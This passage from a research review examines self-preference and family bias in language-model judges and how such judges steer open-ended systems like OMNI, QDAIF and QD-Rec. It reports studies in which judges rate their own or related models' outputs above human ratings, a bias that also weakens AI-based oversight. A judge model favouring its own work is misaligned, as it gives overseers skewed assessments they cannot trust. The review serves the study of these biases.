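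GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, raised the scores of both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. Self-preference followed a different pattern. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

These effects are small in absolute terms, but so are the differences between the models. Most average ratings were between 0.90 and 1.0, the maximum. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about 0.02, comparable to the measured self-preference. The main findings held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length, dropped the answers of the two weakest models, or used ratings from an otherwise excluded model family instead of human ratings.

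The regression assumes that people and judges have the same general tastes, apart from any bias judges have towards related models. It would therefore count a judge's taste for its family's usual format as family preference. Yang and colleagues' self-preference score has the same problem. The team also removed very subjective requests, such as "Tell me a joke", from the prompts. This leaves a gap, because such requests are more like the material of an open-ended loop than factual questions are.

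### Variation by model and by criterion

*PRIMEAPE* includes newer judges and shows that a shared developer does not guarantee a preference. It contains 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human preferences on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each judge and related generator, it calculates how much more the judge favoured the generator's answers than people did, then subtracts the corresponding excess for six control judges from other families. When all the judges see the same pairs, the human figure cancels out, leaving a comparison of judges on the same answers, much like the column method.

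Nine of the twelve combinations showed a preference, of between 5.2 and 11.0 percentage points. In two of the twelve, a model judged itself. Among the other ten, eight were positive:

| Judge | Related generator | Preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | 6.3 |
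| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3-70B | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-70B | 5.2 |

GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of GPT-4. Llama-3.3-70B marked down its own answers by 3.2 points but favoured those of an older model in its family by 5.3. Some of the positive figures may reflect accurate judging, because two of the six control judges, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, were among the three least accurate judges in the benchmark. Weak control judges underrate good answers, so a competent judge could appear to favour a related model when it is only scoring good answers correctly.

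The preference also depended on the criterion, averaging 5.7 points for overall quality, 5.3 for naturalness and 1.7 for safety. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports a similar pattern when judges used a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer can meet or fail. The judges graded answers from HealthBench, a test of how models respond to health questions. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, produced comparatively little bias.

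On the same test, Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges again showed no strong preference for themselves or other Llama models. Detailed criteria therefore did not remove the bias, at least for Gemma. A judge of open-ended behaviour has to rely mostly on subjective criteria, and both studies found more bias on those.

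### Shared components and shared errors

A family name is only a rough guide to how similar two models are, because developers often build on another company's model or train on its output. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that accept images. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. All twelve then rated every caption, both with and without human-written captions for reference, producing 1,296,000 scores.

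The team averaged the scores for each pairing of judge and generator. They then put all judges on the same scale by giving each judge's averages the same mean and spread. They did the same for the averages each generator received, which removes differences in caption quality. The final number is how many standard deviations one judge's rating of a generator lies above or below the other judges' ratings of it.

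All twelve models rated their own captions above the panel's average. Four models built on Qwen language models also tended to favour one another, with positive scores in 9 of their 12 pairings. Only one of the other 494 possible groups of four had more positive scores. The Qwen-based group includes Molmo-7B-D, which was developed by the Allen Institute for AI rather than by Alibaba, Qwen's developer, so a judge from a different developer may still be closely related to the generator.

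LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. One, LLaVA-NeXT, reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector (the component that links its image and language parts) and some of its training data. The other, LLaVA-OneVision, learned partly from captions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model. Koyama and colleagues suggest that such shared resources cause the preference, and *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models trained on data from the judge or its relatives. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, and their developers have not disclosed enough to show why.

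These scores do not measure how large the bias is in rating points, because standardising stretches small differences and compresses large ones. With twelve judges, no score can be further than about 3.3 from zero. LLaVA-1.5's rating of Qwen2.5-VL was close to this limit, at −3.25. Because of this outlier, removing LLaVA-1.5 from the panel raises Qwen2.5-VL's score for its own captions from 0.49 to 0.93.

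Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour models whose errors resemble their own. One of their judges, Gemma-2-27B, assessed 38 models from six families, ranging from 135 million to 72 billion parameters, on roughly 8,700 items each. A judge may accept a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake itself, even if it has no preference for the answer's style, and models from the same family may share more mistakes.

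### A test that found no family effect

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no sign that judges preferred answers from their own model family when rating health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Llama-3.1-405B, Qwen3 and Sarvam-M (from the Indian company Sarvam AI) each answered the same 135 questions. Forty judges rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

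For each question, the team calculated how far a judge rated one model's answer above or below that judge's average for the three answers. They subtracted the same figure for the human raters, and then the average figure for judges from other families. The remainder was −0.035 standard deviations for Qwen, −0.008 for Llama and 0.028 for Sarvam.

They then ran a permutation test, randomly assigning judges to the three answer-writing models 20,000 times while keeping the number of judges per model the same, and recorded how large a preference arose by chance. If judges favoured models from their own family, the true assignment should stand out from the random ones. It did not for any family, with p-values between 0.58 and 0.95.

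The estimates are close to zero, but the test could have missed a moderate preference. If the chance results were roughly normally distributed, the published p-values imply that the threshold for significance was about 0.1 standard deviations for Sarvam and at least about 0.2 for Qwen and Llama. The judges' ratings were also noisy. On this dataset, the 14 unmodified judges had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings and 0.18 with one another. The team had also trained most of the Sarvam judges on human ratings or shown them examples of such ratings, which could have weakened an existing preference.

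The same paper gives further evidence that belonging to the same family is not the main reason judges are similar. Among the 14 unmodified judges, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers, and a pair of Qwen3 models ranked fourth. In the *PRIMEAPE* results, judges from the same family agreed about as much as other pairs did, scoring 0.30 and 0.29 respectively on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges from many developers may therefore share much of what they prefer, and some may also slightly favour their own family.

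### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The estimator alone cannot explain the null result, since Mukherjee and colleagues also compared different judges on the same answers. The choice of model families probably matters more. GPT, Claude and Gemma judges showed clear preferences elsewhere, but none of them wrote answers for this test. Llama did, but its preference was the smallest in Awuni and colleagues' panel, absent in *Play Favorites* and weak on HealthBench, so a result near zero for Llama is unsurprising.

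The results conflict mainly on Qwen. Awuni and colleagues measured a lift of 0.076 for Qwen 2.5, whereas the estimate for Qwen3 is slightly negative. The difference between model versions may explain this. Language could also contribute, since answers in English may show their author's habits more strongly than answers in Kannada, but nobody has tested this. Subjectivity is a less likely explanation, because all four health criteria were subjective and other studies found that subjective criteria increase the bias.

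The significance tests also support different conclusions. Awuni and colleagues' main test varies the prompts and shows that their four judges would probably favour models from their own families on new prompts of the same sort, but it cannot show that judges from other families would do the same. Mukherjee and colleagues vary the judges, which comes closer to testing whether family matters in general but requires many judges per family to detect a small effect. When Awuni and colleagues shuffled the family labels instead of the prompts, their evidence was much weaker (p = 0.038 instead of 0.0002). Four labels can be arranged in only 24 ways, so such a test could hardly have given a stronger result.

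Most of the judges in these studies are also a generation or more behind the current frontier models. Awuni and colleagues' judges, from four model families, and the newest judges in *Play Favorites* date from 2024. *PRIMEAPE* includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Mukherjee and colleagues included GPT-5.5, but no GPT model wrote answers for their family test, so the test could not show how GPT-5.5 judges answers from other GPT models.

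## What in a text the judge responds to

Most studies of self-preference hide the author's name from the judge. If the judge still favours its own outputs, something in the text must be responsible. Researchers have studied several possible causes, including how easily the judge can predict the text, whether it can recognise its own writing, and style. Other experiments tell the judge who wrote a text, sometimes falsely, to measure how the claimed authorship affects the score.

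### Familiarity

A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text is usually easy for it to predict. Text from a closely related model should be fairly easy too. A judge that rewards predictable text would therefore favour its own output and that of related models, even without identifying the author.

As a formula, for a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N that answers a prompt q,

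perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | q, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing everything before it. Suppose a model gives the three words of "The printer jammed" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.32. Their product is 0.064, the cube root of that is 0.4, and the perplexity is 1/0.4 = 2.5. If the last word is "hummed", with a probability of 0.04, the product is 0.008, the cube root is 0.2 and the perplexity is 5. One unexpected word has doubled it. A different model might expect "hummed" and give the same sentence a low perplexity.

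Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the familiarity explanation on 33,000 conversations in which a person had compared replies from two chatbots. Eight of the chatbots acted as judges. The team first measured each judge's bias as the difference between two rates of agreement with people:

Bias = P(judge picks its own reply | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other reply | people preferred that one).

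GPT-4 had the largest bias. People preferred its reply in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, a rate of 0.945. In the 278 pairs where people preferred the other reply, GPT-4 agreed in only 118, a rate of about 0.425 and a difference of 0.520. In one disagreement, the request was to list "the blue items". GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own reply.

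A fair judge could score almost as high on this measure if people sometimes vote for the worse reply. Suppose the judge's own reply is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people choose wrongly in one pair out of ten. The judge's replies then get 82 votes, 81 of them correct, and the other replies get 18, only 9 of them correct. A judge that always picks the better reply agrees with 81 of the 82 votes and 9 of the 18, so its bias is 0.988 − 0.5 = 0.488. In the real data, GPT-4's replies won 88% of the votes, so much of its 0.520 bias may come from voting errors.

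The perplexity test doesn't depend on that number. Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies. Within each group, they compared how often the judge chose a given reply with how often people did. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did, and so did several Llama models the team added later.

They then separated the pairs that included one of the judge's own replies from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose much the same way in both sets. For those four, whether the judge had written a reply seemed to have no effect on its choice beyond how predictable the reply was.

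The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because the team could not obtain its perplexities. No one changed a reply's perplexity while keeping its quality fixed, either. Predictable prose is often clear prose, so judges may be responding to clarity instead. Comparing judges with people corrects for this only if both value clarity equally. The same doubt applies to the 61% drop in the family coefficient that Awuni and colleagues found after allowing for predictability.

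More recent evidence suggests that familiarity explains only part of the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* measures how often a judge marks a criterion as met when the answer fails it. The judge's rate for its own answers is divided by its rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of health answers that were most predictable to nine open-weight judges, the ratio was 1.03, so authorship made almost no difference. For the most predictable quarter of computer programs it was 1.48, which suggests that something besides familiarity also contributed. The ratios for less predictable outputs are too uncertain to support much of a conclusion, except on the health questions, where judges were harsher on their own unpredictable answers than on other models'.

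*Fairness or Fluency?* compared answers in different languages and found only a weak relation between perplexity and preference, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. For the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

### Self-recognition

A judge might instead recognise its own writing and favour it for that reason. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model. Each model summarised news articles from two collections with human-written summaries. It then saw its own summary beside one from another model or a person and had to say, in separate trials, which was better and which it had written. "Recognition" here means only picking the right summary and does not imply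 that a model is aware of itself.

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from the human ones.

To find out whether recognition causes the preference, the team trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using pairs of summaries from 500 articles, and tested them on 500 others. Both models' accuracy rose above 90%. Across the trained and untrained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relation was close to linear. The relation also appeared when the training articles came from one collection and the test articles from the other.

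On average, judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before training to those they wrote after, which suggests that training had not simply made the models write better summaries. The team also trained some copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These copies fell on the same line as the rest, which the team took as evidence that the training procedure had not distorted the result.

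The controls don't rule out a less interesting explanation. Both questions ask the model to choose between two summaries, so training it to choose its own when asked about authorship could make it choose its own out of habit when asked about quality. A copy trained to choose longer summaries might also change its answers to both questions together, and so stay on the line.

Panickssery and colleagues present their results as initial evidence for a causal link. They had no independent ratings of quality, and before training, GPT-3.5 reversed 58% of its preferences when the two summaries were swapped. They also point out that some controls can't establish whether the link is causal, even in principle. If a model recognises its summaries by their length, length is part of how recognition works and can't be treated as an alternative explanation.

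Later studies disagree about how common recognition is. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition across ten models, according to the review of earlier work in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). But the nine open-weight judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* were more lenient towards outputs that they identified as their own:

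| Material | Leniency ratio, own output recognised | Leniency ratio, own output not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programs (LiveCodeBench) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Health answers (HealthBench) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The difference is large for programs and within the margin of error for instruction following. The result for programs doesn't show that recognition caused the leniency. A judge may find its most typical outputs both easy to recognise and easy to predict, so familiarity alone could explain the pattern.

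The same study found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they assessed one at a time. It suggests that a direct comparison makes the judge's own answer easier to identify. Panickssery and colleagues likewise found that models were worse at recognising their own summaries when they saw only one. But side-by-side comparison also strengthens other biases.

### Style and training data

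Experimenters can change the style of an answer directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, which was either "attractive" or humorous. They then recalculated the DBG score, the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the rate under the gold judgment, with DeepSeek-V3 no longer among the gold judges. The scores fell in all four of these examples:

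| Judge | New style | DBG score before (points) | DBG score after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, base model | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

(A base model has not had post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant.) The team concluded that style contributes to self-preference and that content may account for the rest. To check whether rewriting had changed the meaning, they compared embeddings of one model's answers before and after, and the two sets largely overlapped.

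Part of the drop could have come from DeepSeek-V3 improving the answers it rewrote. As with the smallest Qwen judge, nearly random choices can produce a high DBG score when the judge's own answers are poor. DeepSeek-V3 is much stronger than an 8-billion-parameter base model and may have repaired some of that model's clumsier answers. The gold judges would then have chosen those answers more often, lowering the score even if the judge's preferences played no part. This is less of a concern for the two larger models, but their scores were small to begin with.

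Rewriting also changes several possible causes of self-preference at once. An answer reworded by DeepSeek is probably both less predictable to the judge that wrote the original and harder for it to recognise. The experiment therefore shows that wording matters, but it is less clear why.

The second experiment changed the judges. Chen, Wang and colleagues took the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and trained both on UltraChat-200k, a collection of conversations. If self-preference comes partly from the habits that each developer's own data instils, two models with the same post-training data should show less of it. Before training, their DBG scores were 10.5 and 2.1 points. Afterwards they were 2.1 and 1.1. The developers' own assistant versions of the two models, which had different post-training, scored 6.1 and 7.6. (The paper calls the first pair "Instruct" models too, but the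 comparison makes sense only if they are the base models.)

The judges may have become less partial, or the models' answers may have become so alike that the judges had fewer differences to respond to. In the second case, both judges could still favour UltraChat-style answers over any others. The experiment can't rule this out because it did not include answers from a third model with different training. In an open-ended loop, two such judges might look impartial between their own two models and still reject the same unusual candidates.

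### Labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed wording from the comparison by giving ten models the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for one story, and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, so the models had distinct tastes.

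The same ten models then judged all 300 selections without labels, on scales from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Most of this difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. The self-preference coefficient was 0.18 points for all ten judges and 0.003 after excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

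That result is an average, and judges varied widely around it. Self-preference had a standard deviation of 0.41 points across judges in a version of the regression that allowed it to vary by judge, so some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down.

In the second experiment, the team paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one from another model. The judge then scored each selection twice more, once with a note calling it "your own selection" and once with a note attributing it to another language model. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Neither the true source nor the accuracy of the label made a significant difference.

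All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to selections labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six judges scored higher under the "own" label and lower under the "other model" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores under the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "other model" label.

A smaller repeat used research proposals written by the same ten models, all of which Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. In a loop designed to find interesting behaviour, the judge would probably score something close to novelty and excitement.

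Chae and colleagues consider the first experiment evidence against familiarity, since a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it, yet it did not favour them on average. But they did not measure perplexity, and a model's own selection may be no easier for it to predict than another model's, because all the sentences came from the same list in random order. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a general preference for its own selections than against a preference for predictable wording.

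They also suggest that their results fit a broad version of the self-recognition account, in which self-preference depends on whether the judge regards a text as its own, however it comes to do so. But a judge that responds to an authorship label may still be unable to work out authorship without one. In an earlier test of labels, Panickssery and colleagues gave judges summaries with the source labels swapped. On one of two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as their own. The swap had no clear effect on either model with the other collection, or on Llama 2 with either collection.

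In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that showing judges the real model names slightly reduced self-preference. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from US physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question. Without names, judges placed their own answer 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges placed the same answer. The largest gap was for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers came at about position 1.7 in its own rankings and about 4.7 in the others'. When the team repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with every answer's model named, average self-preference fell from 1.24 positions to 1.15.

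The form of the label may explain why the two studies differ. "Your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, but a model's name does so only if the judge recognises the name as its own. Ansari and colleagues' standard instructions cast the judge as an expert US physician, which is unlikely to have helped it recognise its name. Nobody has tested both kinds of label on the same material.

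The results without labels also differ, possibly because the judges saw different amounts of each model's wording. Ansari and colleagues' judges saw complete answers and all favoured their own, while Chae and colleagues' judges saw only selected sentences and on average did not favour their own. This fits the idea that blind judges respond to how a model writes, but it is not conclusive because the studies also used different judges and tasks, and Ansari and colleagues have not finished checking the rankings against physicians' assessments.

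### What each cause would do in a loop

None of these experiments used trajectories from agents without a task, so what follows is prediction. In the invented sandbox loop, the same model produced both the tidy weather table and the oddly annotated run with the clicking sensor, so if that model is also the judge, it is judging its own work in both cases.

A judge that responds to familiarity would still favour the weather table over the clicking sensor because the table is easier for it to predict, even though the sensor run came from the judge's own model family. Replacing the generator with an unrelated model would not protect unusual runs, because the judge would favour predictable runs from any model. Removing names from the trajectories would make no difference either.

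If the judge responds to style, the outcome depends on how each report is written. A clicking-sensor report in the same tidy prose as the weather table would lose less often, and having one model rewrite every report should reduce the bias. But if the behaviour itself is also unfamiliar to the judge, rewriting would help only in part, because the decision to listen to weather data would still be unusual however it was described.

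Self-recognition would matter most in a loop with several generators. The judge would favour runs from its own model on every turn, and later runs would increasingly build on that model's work. Hiding authorship should help, but deleting names would not be enough if the judge can recognise its model's writing. If the only generator is also the judge, both runs would be favoured equally and the preference would cancel out, unless the judge recognised one more easily. The more typical run would then have the advantage, much as it would if the judge preferred familiar text.

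Labels would affect the judge only if the loop supplied them, which could easily happen by accident. For example, a prompt might ask the judge to compare a new run with "your earlier work" from the archive. If judges of trajectories respond as Chae and colleagues' judges did, the label would favour the older run whether or not the judge's model had produced it, and new behaviour would find it harder to enter the archive. If the loop instead scores runs one at a time and keeps everything above a fixed mark, labelling every run as the judge's own could let weaker ones in. In both cases, the developer could remove the effect by deleting the label from the prompt.

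## Where a judge decides what persists in open-ended systems

Researchers have built systems in which a judge model decides what an agent practises or which texts stay in an archive. They wanted to know whether a judge makes the search more productive, and none set out to measure self-preference. But the designs show where self-preference could enter, and some results are evidence on whether a judge narrows what these systems produce.

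### Choosing what an agent practises

A robot in a simulated kitchen could spend all its training on rearranging the silverware. It can learn each new arrangement, so a program that looks for tasks on which the robot is improving will keep choosing them. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, added a language model to pick out the tasks that people would find interesting. One of their tests used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where the system chose tasks as follows:

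1. It tested the agent regularly and gave more weight to tasks on which the success rate had recently changed.
2. GPT-3 read a description of the game, the tasks that the agent already did well and the tasks to assess, and predicted which of these people would find interesting.
3. The system multiplied the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then converted the weights into probabilities.

Boring tasks therefore stayed in the pool but were rarely chosen. If 10 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all showed equal progress, the boring ones would together get about 0.9% of the practice instead of 90%.

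The team compared this system with one that used learning progress alone and one that drew tasks at random. They repeated the comparison in BabyAI, a grid of rooms with keys and doors, and in AI2-THOR, a realistic kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

| Setting | Random tasks | Learning progress only | With the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
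| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter result mainly shows that GPT-3 can recognise repetition. Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which 15 tasks were interesting, then added 90 boring variations (such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood) and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. An idealised filter did hardly better than GPT-3. Self-preference could not have affected the result, because no model had written the tasks.

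In the kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks, so its preferences shaped the pool before any selection took place. The other two methods combined object states at random, which mostly produced tasks too hard to learn. The gap between 13 and 2 may therefore be due more to the tasks' difficulty than to how interesting they were.

Zhang and colleagues expected such a judge to become less reliable once a system optimised against it. They cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They warned that if developers trained a task generator to satisfy the judge, the judge's approval might no longer indicate that a task was interesting.

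### A filter in front of the archive

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended this approach to tasks written as computer code and gave the judge a more final say. Their loop trains a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive, turn and jump. One cycle works like this:

1. The system draws a task at random from the archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones that the robot failed.
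2. A language model reads these and describes a new task. A model then writes the simulation for it in Python.
3. A judge compares the description and the code with the most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether the new task is interesting. If it is not, the system discards it.
4. The robot trains on the task, and a short program checks whether it succeeded.
5. The task enters the archive as a success, or as a failure if several revisions don't help.

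When the judge rejects a task, the effect lasts longer than when the robot fails at one. Failed tasks stay in the archive, where they can lead the generator to propose something easier, but a rejected task leaves nothing for later cycles to use.

The same generator writes every task except the three that start the archive, so a judge's preference for that generator's writing would cancel out. A preference for familiar material could still count against unusual tasks.

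In one run with training, the robot succeeded at 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected only one task. The generator is also instructed to propose interesting tasks, so most of the steering in that run probably happened before the judge evaluated them.

To measure variety, Faldor and colleagues embedded each task's description and code with a separate OpenAI model. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, divided the result into a grid (with 50 divisions per side, for example) and counted the cells that contained at least one task. This measure, cell coverage, does not depend on the judge's verdicts. The full system covered more cells than either a version without the archive or a version without the notion of interestingness.

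That second result is evidence that a judge doesn't always narrow a loop. It fits the judge's role here, which is to reject tasks too similar to earlier ones. But the version without interestingness lacked both the judge and the generator's instruction to produce interesting tasks, so the experiment can't show how much the judge contributed.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper's reported p < 0.05 suggests. That value comes from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the results, on three runs per version. With so few runs, the exact test can't give a value below 0.05, even if every run of one version beats every run of the other. The reported value must come from an approximation or from testing units smaller than a run.

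Faldor and colleagues also counted the tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solved, and that a language model rated as interesting. The full system scored highest on this measure too. But the measure relies partly on the same kind of judgment that had guided the loop, so it is less informative than cell coverage.

### Keeping the best text in each category

A quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate it finds in each of many categories. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used language models for every part of such a search, which they call QDAIF. In one task, the models wrote short stories about a spy and a politician, sorted into 20 categories ranging from horror to romance.

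On each turn, the system picks a story from the grid at random and puts it into a prompt for a 13-billion-parameter model, which writes a similar one. The system then prompts a second model, the judge, with two questions about the new story. The first is whether it is a good story on the requested topic, and the probability of "yes" relative to "no" becomes its quality score. The second is about its genre, and the probabilities of the answers determine its cell. The system adds the new story if that cell is empty, or replaces the story already there if it has a lower score.

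The grid limits the effect of a biased judge. A judge that prefers romance can't eliminate horror stories, because stories compete only within a cell. But the judge's preferences still decide which stories survive within each cell, so over time a horror cell might hold only the kind of horror story the judge prefers. The judge also assigns stories to cells, so a story it misclassifies competes in the wrong cell.

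These systems also don't preserve variety that nobody specified. When the team sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted.

For poems, the same model, GPT-4, rewrote a poem from the archive, rated the new one from 1 to 10 and assigned it to one of 25 cells, each combining a form such as the haiku with a tone such as "dark". After 200 turns, the best scores in all the cells added up to 130 out of 250. Asking GPT-4 for 200 poems gave a total of 76, and rewriting the same starting poem each time gave 99. GPT-4 gave all the ratings in these totals, so they show that the search found more poems that GPT-4 rated highly, in more of the categories that it recognised.

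### What people thought of the selected texts

For stories and opinion pieces, Bradley and colleagues also ran simpler methods for 2,000 turns each. The "quality only" version had no grid and kept the 100 texts the judge scored highest. "Random search" drew its examples from a similar pool but kept every text, so it is close to a neutral control that runs the same loop without selection. The fixed prompt used the same three handwritten examples throughout.

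QDAIF beat all of these on the judge's own scores. The quality-only version was no better overall than the fixed prompt, and it was often worse on stories sorted by genre. Each score is the sum of the judge's ratings for the best text in each cell, so it combines quality with variety. The quality-only version kept whatever the judge rated highest, so its weakness was probably a lack of variety, but the combined score isn't enough to confirm this.

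Six annotators, all co-authors or colleagues, then rated texts without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows their average rating on a five-point scale and a score that combines the quality and variety they found.

| Method | Average human rating | Human score for quality and variety |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 4.133 | 0.767 |
| Same prompt, examples shuffled | 3.500 | 0.696 |
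| Random search | 3.300 | 0.606 |
| Quality only | 3.533 | 0.650 |
| QDAIF | 3.900 | 0.772 |

QDAIF's lead over the fixed prompt nearly disappeared when people scored the texts. Selection by the judge did help a little, as the quality-only version scored above random search. But each row covers only 15 texts with two ratings each, so small differences may be due to chance. The texts also came from widely spaced cells, so the study provides little evidence of how much of the grid each method filled.

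Bradley and colleagues suspected that some texts scored well without being good. Human ratings rose with the judge's score over most of the scale, but not between 0.995 and 1. A new text has to outscore one that has already outscored others, so late in a run many comparisons could fall within this range. The system would then keep replacing texts even though a higher score no longer meant a better text.

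Even so, a flawed judge did better than a substitute that needs less compute. When the team scored opinion pieces by how close their embeddings were to a description of the topic, people rated the resulting texts 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for the matching run with a language model as judge.

### Duels for a place in the archive

Newer systems can avoid fixed categories by having the judge decide what counts as new. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) applies this approach to recommendations, such as which company a firm should acquire. The list of companies is fixed but the reasons for choosing one are open-ended, so the archive stores each company with a written reason, an embedding and a score.

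On each turn, the system picks a company, and a Claude model writes a reason for acquiring it after reading three earlier recommendations from the archive. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, then compares the new recommendation with its three nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is novel. A novel recommendation enters the archive immediately. Otherwise, the judge must choose between the new recommendation and its nearest neighbour, and the archive keeps only the one chosen.

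The judge isn't told which recommendation in a duel is the newcomer, so it can't favour one for being established. The system also randomises their order, so position bias helps newcomers and incumbents equally on average, although it still adds noise to each duel.

Ishida and colleagues took the judge from a different family than the generator specifically to prevent self-preference. A preference for predictable text would remain.

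The novelty check may matter more than the direct comparison. In the invented sandbox loop, the run with the clicking sensor lost a direct comparison with the weather table. Under this design, the run would enter the archive without a comparison if the judge classified it as new. If the judge classified it as just another analysis of weather logs, it would face the same comparison as before.

In most of the domains, the judge assesses both quality and novelty. In a test with children's books, Ishida and colleagues instead used the reader's own ratings, which the models never saw, to measure quality and settle the duels. The judge still decided which recommendations were novel, so the reader's ratings did not fully control the archive.

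### When the judge also advises the generator

A judge can influence the next candidate directly as well as choosing its parent. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, built this into a system called MADE, short for Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution. Given a request for a chart, it works as follows:

1. A language model splits the request into requirements that have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the chart has a title.
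2. A second model, the creator, writes four programs. The system runs them and drops any that fail to produce a chart.
3. The judge, GPT-4o, looks at each chart, marks every requirement as met or unmet and writes a critique.
4. The two programs that meet the largest share of requirements become parents, and the best one also survives unchanged.
5. The creator revises the parents according to the critique. The cycle runs three times.

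MADE is not open-ended, because each run has a stated task and an end. But an open-ended loop could use the same kind of feedback, and the judge's preferences would then affect both its marks and its critique. For example, a judge that favours charts with gridlines may also tell the creator to add gridlines to the rest, so the next generation contains more of the charts it favours. The list of requirements restricts the marks to yes or no, but the critique is free text and can carry almost any preference.

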